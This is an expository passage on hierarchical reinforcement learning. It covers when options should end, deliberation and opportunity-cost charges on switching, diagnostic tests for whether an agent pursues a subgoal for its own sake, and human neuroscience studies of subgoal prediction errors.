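The same trade-off can occur in a network that takes no actions in an environment. Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that updates its internal state many times before it answers. Chadha had the network's slow part send its fast part a direction every P updates, in the style of FeUdal Networks. The direction influences each update until the next one replaces it. Training adds a small penalty (weight 0.05) if the internal state doesn't move in that direction.

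Chadha trained the network on ARC and ConceptARC, two sets of coloured-grid puzzles, with values of P from 1 to 8, and measured the loss, or how badly the network predicted the answers.

| How long each direction lasts | Loss |
|---|---|
| No subgoals | 1.640 |
| 1 update | 1.674 |
| 2 updates | 1.638 |
| 3 updates | 1.544 |
| 4 to 8 updates | No higher than 1.590 |

Chadha concludes that holding each direction for 3 to 6 updates works best. When the direction changed at every update, the fast part had no time to make progress in any direction, and the network did worse than without subgoals. When the direction is held for long periods, it goes out of date as the internal state changes, but the loss rose only slightly.

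The evidence for the best period is weaker than it appears from the table. When Chadha repeated the training with P = 3 and five random seeds, the average loss was 1.595, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The worst run reached 1.662, higher than the loss without subgoals. These losses were also all measured on the training puzzles. On a separate set, the loss fell only from 2.316 to 2.308.

A stronger penalty removed the benefit. In a separate experiment with a weight of 0.10 and P = 4, the loss was 1.327 with learned directions, 1.227 without subgoals and 1.230 with random directions. The learned directions therefore seem to have caused the higher loss, although Chadha ran each version only once.

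Each network used the same holding period in training and testing, so the results can't show whether a network trained with P = 3 would do better if it could change direction at every update after training, as Liu and Jing's agents could.

### Choosing separate rules for training and deployment

These results suggest that a designer should decide separately how the agent collects data, what to assume when computing its training targets, and how the agent runs after training.

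1. **Collect data with commitment.** Let the worker run each subgoal to its end, with a time limit for subgoals it can't reach. If there are many options, also try re-choosing at every step.
2. **Train the manager for the way it will run.** If the deployed agent will re-choose at every step, the manager's target should use the best option in the next state, as in the one-stage method. The worker's target should still end where its subtask ends. The manager then learns from data that it collected under a different rule, which can make training less accurate. If so, the designer can use the two-stage method instead.
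3. **Compare stopping rules before deployment.** Run the same trained agent with call-and-return, with a check every few steps, and with re-choosing at every step. Use the same starting states and random events for each, and keep the rule that earns the most task reward. If each subgoal normally lasts a fixed number of steps, the manager's values also need the number of steps left as an input.

If the manager's values are inaccurate, the agent can require a margin before it switches. When every estimate is within e of the true value, an estimated advantage of more than 2e guarantees that switching is better. In the example with two doors, the errors are at most 5, so the margin would be 10. The apparent advantage of turning around is 3, so the robot would carry on to the nearer door.

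The margin also makes the agent slower to drop a subgoal that has become useless. The robot that saw someone take the last cup would gain 4 by turning around, but with a margin of 10 it would still walk to the kitchen. More accurate value estimates would allow a smaller margin.

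## Training an agent to stay with its choice

A designer can apply a switching margin after training, as in the last example, or during training, so that the agent learns options that last. Researchers began applying it during training because agents that learned when to stop an option tended to end up with options that lasted only one step.

### Options learned from task reward alone

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the option-critic, which needs its designer to specify only the number of options. It learns how each option acts, the probability β that the option stops in each state, and which option to start next. The agent judges each action only by the task reward that follows, including reward that arrives after the option has ended. In Dietterich's room with two doors, this would favor the upper door, because the walk beyond it is shorter.

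The rule for learning β follows from the value of arriving in a state s′ while option o is running. The agent either continues with o, which is worth Q(s′, o), or stops and chooses again, which is worth V(s′):

U(s′, o) = (1 − β) × Q(s′, o) + β × V(s′) = Q(s′, o) − β × A(s′, o)

Here A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the option's advantage, or how much more continuing is worth than choosing again. Increasing β by a small amount changes the value on arrival by −A times that amount. Suppose continuing is worth 6, choosing again is worth 8, and β is 0.3. The value on arrival is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6. Raising β to 0.4 increases it by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, to 6.8.

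In practice, β depends on adjustable parameters ϑ, so the agent changes those:

change in ϑ = −α × (∂β/∂ϑ) × A(s′, o)

Changing ϑ also affects Q and V, because they depend on stopping decisions in later states, but each later state adds a term of the same form. Bacon and colleagues prove in their termination gradient theorem that the gradient of the return on the whole task is the sum of these terms, weighted by how often the agent visits each state with each option and discounted for delay. The learned rule is a gradual version of interruption, in which β rises where choosing again is worth more and falls where continuing is worth more.

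### Why the options shrink

This rule does not reward an option for lasting longer. Single actions are enough to solve any MDP, so an agent that maximises return can stop its options at every step without losing any.

That is why the agent can get by with short options. Liu and Jing explain in *When Do Options Help?* why training tends to shorten them. If the agent always takes the most valuable option when it chooses again, V is the largest of the option values, so no option's advantage over V can be above zero. The updates can therefore raise the termination probability β but never lower it.

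Suppose two options are both worth exactly 5, but the agent's estimates fluctuate by 0.01. When the running option has the lower estimate, its advantage is negative and β rises. Otherwise, its advantage is zero and β doesn't change. After enough fluctuations, β is close to 1. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, also attribute the collapse partly to noise in the value estimates.

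When a manager sometimes explores, staying with the best option is worth slightly more than choosing again. If it picks at random 10% of the time between options worth 5 and 4, choosing again is worth 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 4 = 4.95, so staying with the better option has an advantage of 0.05. But if the second option is worth 4.99, the advantage is only 0.0005, far less than the noise.

It is less clear how much the collapse matters for performance. Bacon and colleagues trained their agent in the grid of four rooms and moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. On average over 350 runs, the agent recovered faster than two agents without options. Its options also tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as subgoals. Long options seem a natural explanation for the faster recovery.

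Liu and Jing tested a related explanation, that agents with more options learn better because their actions extend over time. They forced some agents to choose again after every step and limited each episode to 1,000 steps. In a version with a penalty of 1 for every move, going from one option to eight reduced the average number of steps from 962.5 to 117.4 for agents that learned when to stop an option, and from 963.2 to 122.5 for agents forced to stop after each step. Extra options therefore helped almost as much when no option could last more than one step.

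The researchers traced the benefit to a fault inside the options. In many states, an option settled on the first action that looked good and never tried another. In one set of tests, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. With eight options, all eight were stuck in the same state only 3.9% of the time. When the researchers made a single option take random actions 10% of the time in the second half of training, the average fell from 307 steps to 55 in the version with a reward only at the goal. All 350 runs improved. Most of the evidence comes from one small grid, but the option-critic first looked successful on that same grid.

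### A charge for ending an option

Bacon and colleagues kept their options from getting shorter on Atari games by adding 0.01 to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this fix in *When Waiting is not an Option*. Choosing an option takes computation, while following one takes little, so a good set of options lets the agent choose rarely. Their method penalizes the agent by a deliberation cost η each time an option ends.

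A longer option spreads this charge over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its expected discounted duration is:

1 + γκ + (γκ)² + … = 1 / (1 − γκ)

Dividing η by this duration gives an average penalty of (1 − γκ)η per step. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.02, the penalty per step is 0.02 for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.002 for one that continues with probability 0.9.

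The agent now maximises task reward minus charges. With the subscript c marking values that include future charges, the value on arrival becomes:

U_c = (1 − β) × Q_c + β × (V_c − η) = Q_c − β × (A_c + η)

The cost-augmented value of running option o from state s is then the expected value of r + γU_c(s′, o). The derivative of the value on arrival with respect to β is now −(A_c + η) instead of −A. The charge therefore acts as a margin, and β falls as long as the option's value is greater than V_c − η.

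Suppose continuing is worth 5.00 and choosing again is worth 5.01 before subtracting the deliberation cost η. The advantage of continuing is −0.01, so without the cost β rises. With η = 0.02, the advantage plus the cost is 0.01, so β falls and the agent learns to keep the option. If choosing again were worth 5.03, the sum would be −0.01 and the agent would learn to drop the option.

The agent in this example keeps an option worth 0.01 less than the alternative only because the designer's objective penalizes it for ending options. Its persistence can therefore reduce task reward. If the agent finds the best policy under this penalty, it loses at most η times the discounted number of endings it avoids. With γ = 0.99, that number can be as high as 99, so the limit for η = 0.02 can be almost 2. This limit guarantees nothing in a task whose only reward is 1 at the goal, because the agent cannot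 lose more than 1 there anyway.

Unlike a pseudo-reward for reaching a state, the penalty doesn't make any particular state attractive. With η = 0.02, the robot that could gain 4 by turning back from the empty kitchen would still learn to do so.

Harb and colleagues tested two versions. The first includes all future charges in the values, as above. The second learns its values from task reward alone and adds η only when it updates β. This update accounts for the charge for ending the current option but ignores later charges. However, the option values still measure task reward, which a manager needs to compare options.

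### What happened on Atari games

Harb and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games for up to 80 million frames. Options soon ended at every step unless the agent received a penalty for switching options, which made them last longer. In Amidar, where the player must cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the options trained with the penalty ran along whole stretches of path and ended at intersections.

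The final scores were less orderly:

| Charges counted | η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Current ending only | 0.010 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| Current ending only | 0.020 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Current ending only | 0.030 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| All future endings | 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
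| All future endings | 0.010 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| All future endings | 0.015 | 650 | 3,500 | 416 | 14,275 |
| All future endings | 0.020 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| All future endings | 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| All future endings | 0.030 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

The score rose from 512 to 880 on Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 on Hero at the best setting for each game. But three of the nine charges did worse than no charge on Amidar, and four did worse on Breakout. One charge scored 0 on Hero, while the next higher one scored 13,835. The 0 looks more like a failed run than an effect of the charge, but Harb and colleagues report no spreads that would settle it. Picking the best of nine settings afterwards also makes the gains look larger than a designer should expect.

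These 2017 results are mainly of historical interest. They show that a penalty can prevent the collapse, but the evidence that it raises scores is weaker.

### Charges that shrink with time

A fixed charge needs tuning, so some researchers have tried to make it adjust itself. Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, set it to:

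η = 1 / (1 + κ)

Here κ is a counter, unrelated to the continuation probability above. It goes up by one when an option ends and was the same as the previous option, and it resets to zero when the agent changes options. The penalty therefore starts at 1 and falls to 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

They compared this with the plain option-critic, using ten runs per task. Average reward rose from 329 to 415 on Cart Pole, from 191 to 226 on Lunar Lander, from 681 to 1,287 on the simulated Ant robot and from 1,738 to 2,001 on Half Cheetah. They don't report results for a fixed penalty, so it's unclear whether adjusting it helped.

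The formula also implicitly assumes a certain scale of rewards. In a grid where the goal gives a reward of 1, no option can be worth more than 1, so an initial penalty of 1 is larger than any possible difference between options. In a game with rewards in the thousands, the same penalty hardly matters. Leal and colleagues warn that an agent could become too dependent on one option and suggest smoothing the counter.

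### Charging for what the agent would give up

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, base the charge on how much better the current option is than the best of the others:

target charge = max(0, Q(s, o) − best Q among the other options)

If the current option is worth 5.00 and the best alternative 4.20, the target is 0.80. If the best alternative is worth 5.01, the target is zero.

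The agent can't learn such a charge by maximising its return after charges. Suppose options end ten times per episode and the agent's behaviour stays fixed. Ignoring discounting, a charge of 0.5 lowers the return by 5, a charge of 0.1 lowers it by 1, and a charge of zero doesn't lower it at all. Training would therefore push the charge to zero. In symbols, the expected return after charges is:

J_c = J₀ − E[ Σ γᵗ × β × C ]

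J₀ is the return from task reward alone, and C is the charge, which can't be negative. The derivative with respect to C is never positive, so Ammoura and colleagues train the charge separately. They reduce the squared difference between C and the target above, holding the target fixed during each update.

The stopping probability β then falls when C + γA is positive. Suppose the values are exact and the manager always picks the best option. If the current option is the best, its advantage is zero and the charge is positive, so β falls. If another option is better, the charge is zero and the advantage is negative, so β rises. The agent would therefore switch from the option worth 5.00 to the one worth 5.01, a switch that the fixed charge of 0.02 prevented.

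This design addresses the one-way drift described by Liu and Jing. When the estimates of two equal options fluctuate, a low estimate for the running option still raises β, but a high estimate now lowers it. In the ideal case, the agent also loses no task reward, because it never keeps an inferior option. A real agent has to estimate both the values and the charge, so after a sudden change, an outdated charge can keep it on an option that is no longer the best. The charge is also part of the values the agent uses to calculate the next target, and Ammoura and colleagues leave open whether this process always converges.

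### Results in Four Rooms

Ammoura and colleagues compared five agents, each with four options, in a grid of four rooms with a reward of 1 at the goal. They trained ten seeds of each for 5,000 episodes and tested every seed on 100 more. Every agent reached the goal in every test episode, so the differences lie in how long it took. The table gives averages and standard deviations across seeds:

| Charge | Steps to goal | Discounted return | Option endings | Changes of option | Steps per option |
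|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 0.794 ± 0.053 | 17.1 ± 7.3 | 7.4 ± 4.5 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
| Fixed, η = 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 0.777 ± 0.087 | 18.5 ± 13.3 | 10.3 ± 9.4 | 1.7 ± 0.2 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 0.777 ± 0.050 | 11.5 ± 3.6 | 5.2 ± 2.5 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| Duration-based | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 0.623 ± 0.102 | 1.6 ± 0.6 | 1.0 ± 0.5 | 27.3 ± 16.7 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 0.843 ± 0.032 | 6.7 ± 1.8 | 5.0 ± 1.6 | 3.0 ± 1.5 |

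The agent with the duration-based charge stayed with each option for about 27 steps and took more than twice as long to reach the goal as the agent with no charge, as expected when the charge starts at the full value of the goal. The fixed charges made options last slightly longer but didn't shorten the routes.

The opportunity-cost agent took 28% fewer steps than the plain option-critic, but its options still lasted only three steps on average, far fewer than it takes to cross a room. The result is therefore better evidence for the benefit of well-timed switching than for the benefit of long options.

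### Results in Pinball

In Pinball, the agent steers a ball with momentum around obstacles. Each push gives a reward of −5, doing nothing gives −1, and reaching the goal gives 10,000. Ammoura and colleagues trained agents on one layout for 250 episodes, using ten seeds. They then either moved the goal or changed the obstacles to block the old route, and trained for another 250 episodes. They tested a fixed charge of η = 0.02 with two discount factors. The other two agents used γ = 0.999, so the fairer comparison is with the fixed charge at that discount factor.

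| Stage and measure | Fixed, γ = 0.99 | Fixed, γ = 0.999 | Duration-based | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout, success (%) | 82.6 ± 36.5 | 92.6 ± 10.2 | 95.3 ± 3.6 | 99.2 ± 0.4 |
| Original layout, steps | 2,111 ± 3,570 | 1,458 ± 1,144 | 1,188 ± 544 | 866 ± 217 |
| Goal moved, success in first 10 (%) | 18.0 ± 24.4 | 18.0 ± 38.2 | 15.0 ± 26.8 | 52.0 ± 27.4 |
| Goal moved, success in all 250 (%) | 73.9 ± 39.7 | 87.8 ± 6.3 | 89.3 ± 11.0 | 96.8 ± 3.7 |
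| Goal moved, steps | 2,757 ± 3,891 | 1,501 ± 681 | 1,403 ± 1,070 | 561 ± 352 |
| Obstacles changed, success in first 10 (%) | 81.0 ± 40.1 | 87.0 ± 30.9 | 74.0 ± 31.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Obstacles changed, success in all 250 (%) | 80.0 ± 42.1 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 96.1 ± 7.3 | 99.9 ± 0.2 |
| Obstacles changed, steps | 2,097 ± 4,157 | 374 ± 272 | 760 ± 759 | 198 ± 103 |

The largest difference appeared just after the goal moved. In the first ten episodes, the opportunity-cost agent succeeded 52% of the time and the fixed-charge agent 18%. The standard deviation of 38.2 around that 18% average is possible only if one seed succeeded in all ten episodes, another in eight, and the other eight seeds in none. All ten seeds eventually recovered with each of the three charges at γ = 0.999, meaning that they reached 90% success over some stretch of 20 episodes. With the fixed charge at γ = 0.99, eight of ten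 did so after each change.

The fixed penalty may have been too small to be a strong baseline in Pinball. It was 0.02, which is tiny next to the goal reward of 10,000, and Ammoura and colleagues do not mention rescaling the rewards. They say they chose the fixed penalties that worked best overall across their environments, but a penalty suited to Pinball's rewards would be a better test. They also left out the plain option-critic in Pinball, so the results don't show how much any of the penalties helped.

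They attribute the faster recovery to the charge itself, which shrinks when the old option loses value. That is plausible, but they report option lengths only for Four Rooms, so the Pinball results don't show whether the agent switched sooner after the change. This agent also performed best before the change, so it may have learned better options. The Pinball figures come from episodes in which the agent was still learning, so they don't separate how well it behaved from how fast it learned.

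### Stopping in predictable places

Harutyunyan and colleagues removed task reward from the stopping rule altogether. Their termination critic trains each option to end in as few different states as possible, while the option's actions still come from task reward. It measures the spread of end states by their entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x. An option that ends in one of four cells with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If it always ends in the same cell, the entropy is 0, the minimum, regardless of which cell it is. In practice, the method tends to select a cell that the agent already visits often.

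Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the termination critic with the deliberation cost in four rooms, using images as input and moving the goal among eight places every 20 episodes. Averaged over all the settings they tried, it learned better throughout. Its options ended in small regions, while options trained with a deliberation cost tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere. In a separate test with handmade options, a planner generally worked faster when the options ended more predictably.

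*Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) describes such options as robust to changes in the reward, because the objective for stopping doesn't depend on state values. This independence is also a risk when a subgoal becomes useless. If a robot's option reliably ends at the kitchen door, the door remains a predictable place to stop even after someone has taken the last cup. The option's actions may eventually change, since they depend on task reward, but nothing in the stopping rule would make the robot turn around halfway. A deliberation cost would at least let it turn around when the gain exceeded η. The opportunity-cost charge would in principle let it do so for any gain, but Ammoura and colleagues did not test their method against the termination critic.

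The objective also has a loophole, because an option that never ends has no end states to spread out. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see their agent exploit this, but they had no general way to rule it out.

### Setting the charge

A deliberation cost is in units of reward, so its effect depends on its size relative to the values it competes with. Harb and colleagues found that the same charge reduced stopping by different amounts in different games. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, found a similar problem on simulated robots. Over 12 seeds, agents with two options and a charge usually learned faster than agents without options, but the gains did not grow in proportion to the size of the charge, η. They attribute this to differences in returns between tasks and over the course of training. If an agent's typical return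 rises from 100 to 1,000 as it learns, a fixed charge becomes one tenth as large relative to the return.

The designer can use the gaps between option values to choose an initial switching penalty. If the estimates vary by about 0.01, and a real change in the task usually makes a difference of 0.5, a penalty of 0.02 to 0.05 should cover most of the noise without delaying useful switches. The designer can then try several penalties around that size, each with several seeds, and rank them by task reward, excluding the penalties. The trials should include changes to the task, since an agent that keeps an option too long may do well until the task changes.

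Switching options sometimes slows a system down, and a deliberation cost can represent that delay. A mixture-of-experts language model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token (a word or part of one). When the experts don't all fit in memory, every change of experts takes time. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) treats a set of permitted experts as an option and trains OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a deliberation cost. Training reduced the share of tokens at which the set changed from more than 50% to less than 5%. The model kept up to 90% of its accuracy on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so the memory savings came with a loss of about a tenth even in the best case.

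Long options also carry a risk that the charge doesn't measure, because the small errors an agent makes at each step when planning with an imperfect model add up. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* calculates how the best stopping probability depends on both the charge and the size of these errors. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Re-Commit*, study a similar trade-off for agents that work from images and text and must decide how many actions to take before looking again.

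### Signs that the agent holds on too long

Long options can be harmless, so the designer has to look at them together with task reward. In Four Rooms, the duration-based agent had options of 27 steps and took routes more than twice as long as the plain agent's. Other warning signs are slow recovery after the task changes and stopping probabilities close to zero in every state.

An agent that uses one option for almost everything may also be holding on to it too long, or the task may need only one. On the standard robot tasks in the 2017 experiments with two options, the agent used one option to build up momentum at the start of an episode and the other from then on. Those tasks mostly require a steady gait, so the agent had little reason to switch. On a task with a slippery block in the robot's path, the agent used one option for hopping and both for getting past the block. The agent without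 options never learned to get past it.

It also helps to record endings and changes of option separately, since endings measure how often the agent has to deliberate and changes measure whether its behaviour is switching. In Four Rooms, the plain option-critic ended an option about 17 times per episode but changed to a different one only about 7 times.

The designer can check the switching penalty directly by freezing the trained agent and letting it interrupt an option whenever choosing again has a higher value than continuing, with values based on task reward alone. If the agent then gets clearly more task reward, the penalty was probably too high.

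## Testing whether a subgoal is pursued for its own sake

Letting a frozen agent interrupt its options can show that its stopping rule reduces task reward. But an agent may also head for a useless subgoal because its manager overvalues that subgoal or because its worker doesn't follow the manager's commands. The agent's path can look the same in all three cases, but a designer would have to change the stopping rule in the first, take the pseudo-reward out of the manager's values in the second, and retrain the worker in the third.

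Four tests can distinguish these causes. Suppose a robot receives a task reward of 1 for reaching a charging point, and its worker receives a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching a doorway on the way. A reward of 1 that is n steps away is worth 0.9ⁿ. (The small grid discounted one time fewer, which would scale every value equally and leave the choices unchanged.) The tester records each move, the active command, and the manager's value for each available command.

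### A shortcut past the subgoal

The usual route takes 10 steps and passes through the doorway at step 3. The tester opens a gap in a wall to create a 6-step route that avoids the doorway. Counting only task reward, the shortcut is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531 and the usual route 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. If the manager's values wrongly include the pseudo-reward, its estimate for the usual route rises by 0.9³ = 0.729 to 1.078. Continued use of the doorway therefore suggests that the cause is the manager's choice of route.

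A manager that has not learned about the gap would also use the doorway. The tester can close the doorway for some training episodes to make the robot use the gap, and then check that the manager's value estimate for the gap is about 0.531. The manager also needs a command that leads through the gap, since otherwise the hierarchy rules out the shortcut.

If the gap opens only after the robot has set out, the robot may instead keep walking to the doorway because of its stopping rule. Under call-and-return execution, it finishes the walk even if the manager already assigns the gap a higher value.

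This test misses small leaks. The shortcut is worth 0.183 more than the usual route, so a leaked pseudo-reward changes the choice only if it is larger than about 0.25.

### Equal routes with the subgoal at different distances

The second test removes the difference in task reward. The robot can choose between two routes of 10 steps, each with its own doorway:

| Doorway reached at | Value from task reward alone | Value with the pseudo-reward added |
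|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 0.349 | 0.729 + 0.349 = 1.078 |
| Step 7 | 0.349 | 0.478 + 0.349 = 0.827 |

A manager values the routes equally if it keeps the pseudo-reward separate, but prefers the near doorway if it includes the pseudo-reward. With exact values, including even a tiny fraction of the pseudo-reward would produce this preference. The tester can measure the strength of the preference by lengthening the second part of the near route. With a full pseudo-reward of 1, the manager would still choose the near doorway if that route took 22 steps and the other took 10.

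An indifferent manager may still pick the same route every time, for example if its program takes the first command on the list when values are equal. The tester should therefore swap the order of the commands and use many different maps. If the manager breaks ties with a coin toss, then in about 96% of tests with 100 choices it will pick the near doorway 40 to 60 times, so a count of 75 would be strong evidence of a preference. The tester should also include choices between routes of different lengths, because a manager that ignores length would also look indifferent when the routes are equally long.

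The manager needs a separate command for each doorway. If a single subtask can end at either one, like Dietterich's Exit, the worker chooses between them. A preference for the near doorway is then probably due to the worker's reward, and the manager's values may be correct.

A near subgoal can also have value for the task. Under call-and-return execution, reaching it sooner lets the manager choose again sooner, which helps if events can change the best route. Because the total number of steps is fixed, a nearer doorway also leaves a longer walk afterwards, which matters if the later steps carry a different penalty from the earlier ones. The test works best on a map with no random events and the same penalty for every step.

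### Withdrawing the subgoal midway

In the third test, the tester changes the command to a different place while the robot is on its way to the doorway. A worker that uses its goal input will change direction on its next move. If the record shows the new command but the robot keeps heading for the doorway, the problem is in the worker, perhaps because it was trained on too few goals.

If the program holds the new command back until the robot reaches the doorway, the stopping rule is responsible for the continued pursuit. The tester can also cancel the command without replacing it and let the manager choose again. If the manager picks the doorway again, its choice is responsible, though that choice may be right if the doorway is still on the best route.

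### A useless subgoal the agent can still reach

In the last test, the tester blocks the far side of the doorway. The worker can still reach the doorway and receive the pseudo-reward, but the attempt ends there without any task reward. A different route to the charging point takes 15 steps and is worth 0.206.

At first, even a manager with no leak will choose the doorway, because the doorway's cached value of 0.349 is out of date. Suppose each wasted trip moves that value a tenth of the way to its new target. Without a leak, the target is 0, and after six trips the value has fallen to 0.185, so the manager switches to the longer route. With the leak, the value starts at 1.078 and falls towards 0.729, so the manager never switches. Both managers choose the doorway on the first few trips, so the tester has to let the manager keep learning to tell which kind it is.

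If the doorway becomes useless while the robot is walking towards it, and the manager's observations include the change, the robot may keep going because of the stopping rule. The manager's recorded values show whether this is the cause. If another command already has a higher value, the manager's choice isn't the problem.

The worker is faulty only if it goes to the doorway when the doorway is not its assigned subgoal, so following an instruction to go there is not evidence of a fault.

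The table gives the predictions for four kinds of agent. The second and fourth can also choose a new command at every step.

| Test | Separate pseudo-reward, re-chooses at every step | Pseudo-reward in the manager's values | Separate pseudo-reward, runs each subgoal to its end | Worker that ignores its commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut open from the start | Takes the shortcut | Uses the doorway if the leak is large enough | Takes the shortcut | Goes to the doorway |
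| Equal routes | No preference | Prefers the near doorway | No preference | Goes to the doorway it trained on |
| Command replaced midway | Turns | Turns, but may go back when the manager chooses again | Turns only if the tester can override the running command | Walks on |
| Doorway made useless, manager keeps learning | Stops going | Keeps going | Stops choosing it, but finishes any walk it has begun | Keeps going |

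### A delivery task for people

Psychologists have applied the logic of the equal-distance test to people. In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) asked participants to steer an on-screen truck with a joystick, first to a package (the subgoal) and then to a house (the goal). On some trials, the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

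The researchers chose places for the package that left the total distance, from the truck to the package to the house, unchanged. These places form an ellipse around the truck and the house. A jump along the ellipse can bring the package nearer to the truck or take it further away without changing the total distance.

Their model gives a reward of 1 at the house and a pseudo-reward of 1 at the package, with γ = 0.9. Before the truck reaches the package, the prediction error for the subgoal after each step is:

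error = 0.9 × 0.9^(new distance) − 0.9^(old distance)

Suppose the package is 5 steps away. After one step it should be 4 steps away, and the prediction error for the subgoal would be 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.590 = 0. If the package instead jumps to 7 steps away, the error is 0.9 × 0.478 − 0.590 = −0.16. The prediction error for the whole delivery is zero in both cases. An agent without pseudo-reward should therefore have no prediction error after such a jump, while a hierarchical agent should have a negative one for the subgoal.

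In the first experiment, nine people completed an average of 190 deliveries each while the researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG. On a third of the trials, the package jumped further away. On another third, it jumped to a place at the same distance from the truck, which controlled for the surprise of seeing it move. The voltage at the top of the head was more negative after jumps that increased the distance (p < 0.01). Earlier studies had found a similar dip after outcomes that were worse than expected.

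The second experiment used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, on 30 other people. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in the anterior insula rose with the size of the predicted error, even after the researchers controlled for how far the package had moved. The nucleus accumbens, which often responds to unexpected rewards, didn't respond to these jumps. In a third experiment with 14 people, only the right nucleus accumbens responded when the package jumped nearer (p < 0.05). The paper gives no standardised effect sizes for the brain results, so their strength is hard to judge.

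### Did people prefer the nearer package?

The brain results could also mean that people treated picking up the package as a reward in itself, which would produce a prediction error when the package moved even without a hierarchy. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues therefore asked 22 people to choose between two packages in each of 100 trials. The packages differed in distance from the truck and in total delivery length.

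| Influence on choice | Average coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance to the house | −7.6 | < 0.001 |
| Distance to the package | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A negative coefficient means people avoided longer distances. They strongly preferred shorter deliveries, but the distance to the package had only about a fiftieth of that effect, which could easily be due to chance. The result was the same for pairs whose total distances were within about 20% of each other, which come closest to the equal-distance test. The researchers also fitted two models to each person's choices, and on average the data favoured the model with no reward for the package by a factor of 4.31.

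People in this task thus behaved like an agent that tracks progress towards a subgoal but ignores the pseudo-reward when it chooses. However, a coefficient near zero doesn't prove that people were exactly indifferent, and two thirds of the trials ended straight after the choice, so participants often didn't have to make the delivery they chose. The brain recordings and the choices also came from separate experiments, so they can't show whether people with a stronger brain response were less indifferent. Finally, participants had practised the task for at most a few hours, so we can conclude little about subgoals that people have pursued for years.

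### The follow-up and the direction of the signal

A prediction error that trains a worker must be positive or negative, because moves that bring the package nearer than expected should become more likely and moves that leave it further away should become less likely. The 2011 MRI experiment with 30 people tested only jumps that increased the distance.

In 2019, Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues scanned 30 people while the package jumped nearer to the truck (*Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*). Activity rose again in the medial prefrontal cortex, the wider area that includes the anterior cingulate, so the region seems to respond to the size of the change in either direction. The researchers suggest that such a signal could control how much a person learns from a surprising event, rather than serve as the reward. The region may instead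 track the distance from the package to the house, which grows when the package moves nearer to the truck and the total distance stays fixed.

The nucleus accumbens showed no effect this time (p = 0.94), which weakens the earlier finding from 14 people. The two experiments have the same reported age range, average age, number of men and run lengths, so they may share some data and shouldn't count as fully independent.

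A further experiment with 40 people used jumps that changed both the distance to the package and the total distance. The medial prefrontal cortex responded only to the change in the total distance. The two changes were moderately correlated (0.31), which made separate effects harder to detect. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues think it is more likely that people pay attention to the package only when nothing about the whole delivery has changed.

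They contrast this with a 2013 study by Diuk, Tsai and colleagues, *Hierarchical Learning Induces Two Simultaneous, but Separable, Prediction Errors in Human Basal Ganglia*. In that study, a separate stimulus gave the information about each level of the task, and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, responded to prediction errors at both levels at once. People may therefore be able to track a subgoal and a goal together when they don't have to work out both from a single event.

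### What a brain signal at a subgoal can show

If a brain signal changes with the distance to a subgoal while the total distance stays fixed, the brain is probably tracking something about the subgoal. The 2011 study also ruled out some simpler explanations. For example, areas that help direct the eyes responded to jumps in general, but their activity didn't follow the predicted error.

Such a signal can't show that a person values the subgoal for its own sake, because the worker in a hierarchical agent learns from prediction errors on the way to every subgoal, even when the manager works perfectly. Only choices can show whether the pseudo-reward affects what the whole agent pursues. Similarly, a designer who looks inside an artificial agent and finds a high value for a doorway can't conclude from that alone that the agent values the doorway for its own sake. The designer trained the worker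 to have such a value, but the value may be a leak if the manager uses it to compare routes.

An unsigned signal is even weaker evidence, because an unexpected change can be important without being good or bad. The choice experiment, which did not rely on brain recordings, is therefore the strongest human evidence for separation.

### Habits of choosing a goal

A person may also keep choosing a goal out of habit. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Cushman and Morris propose that people can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Someone who habitually goes to the gym may choose to go without much thought but still find a new route when the usual road is closed.

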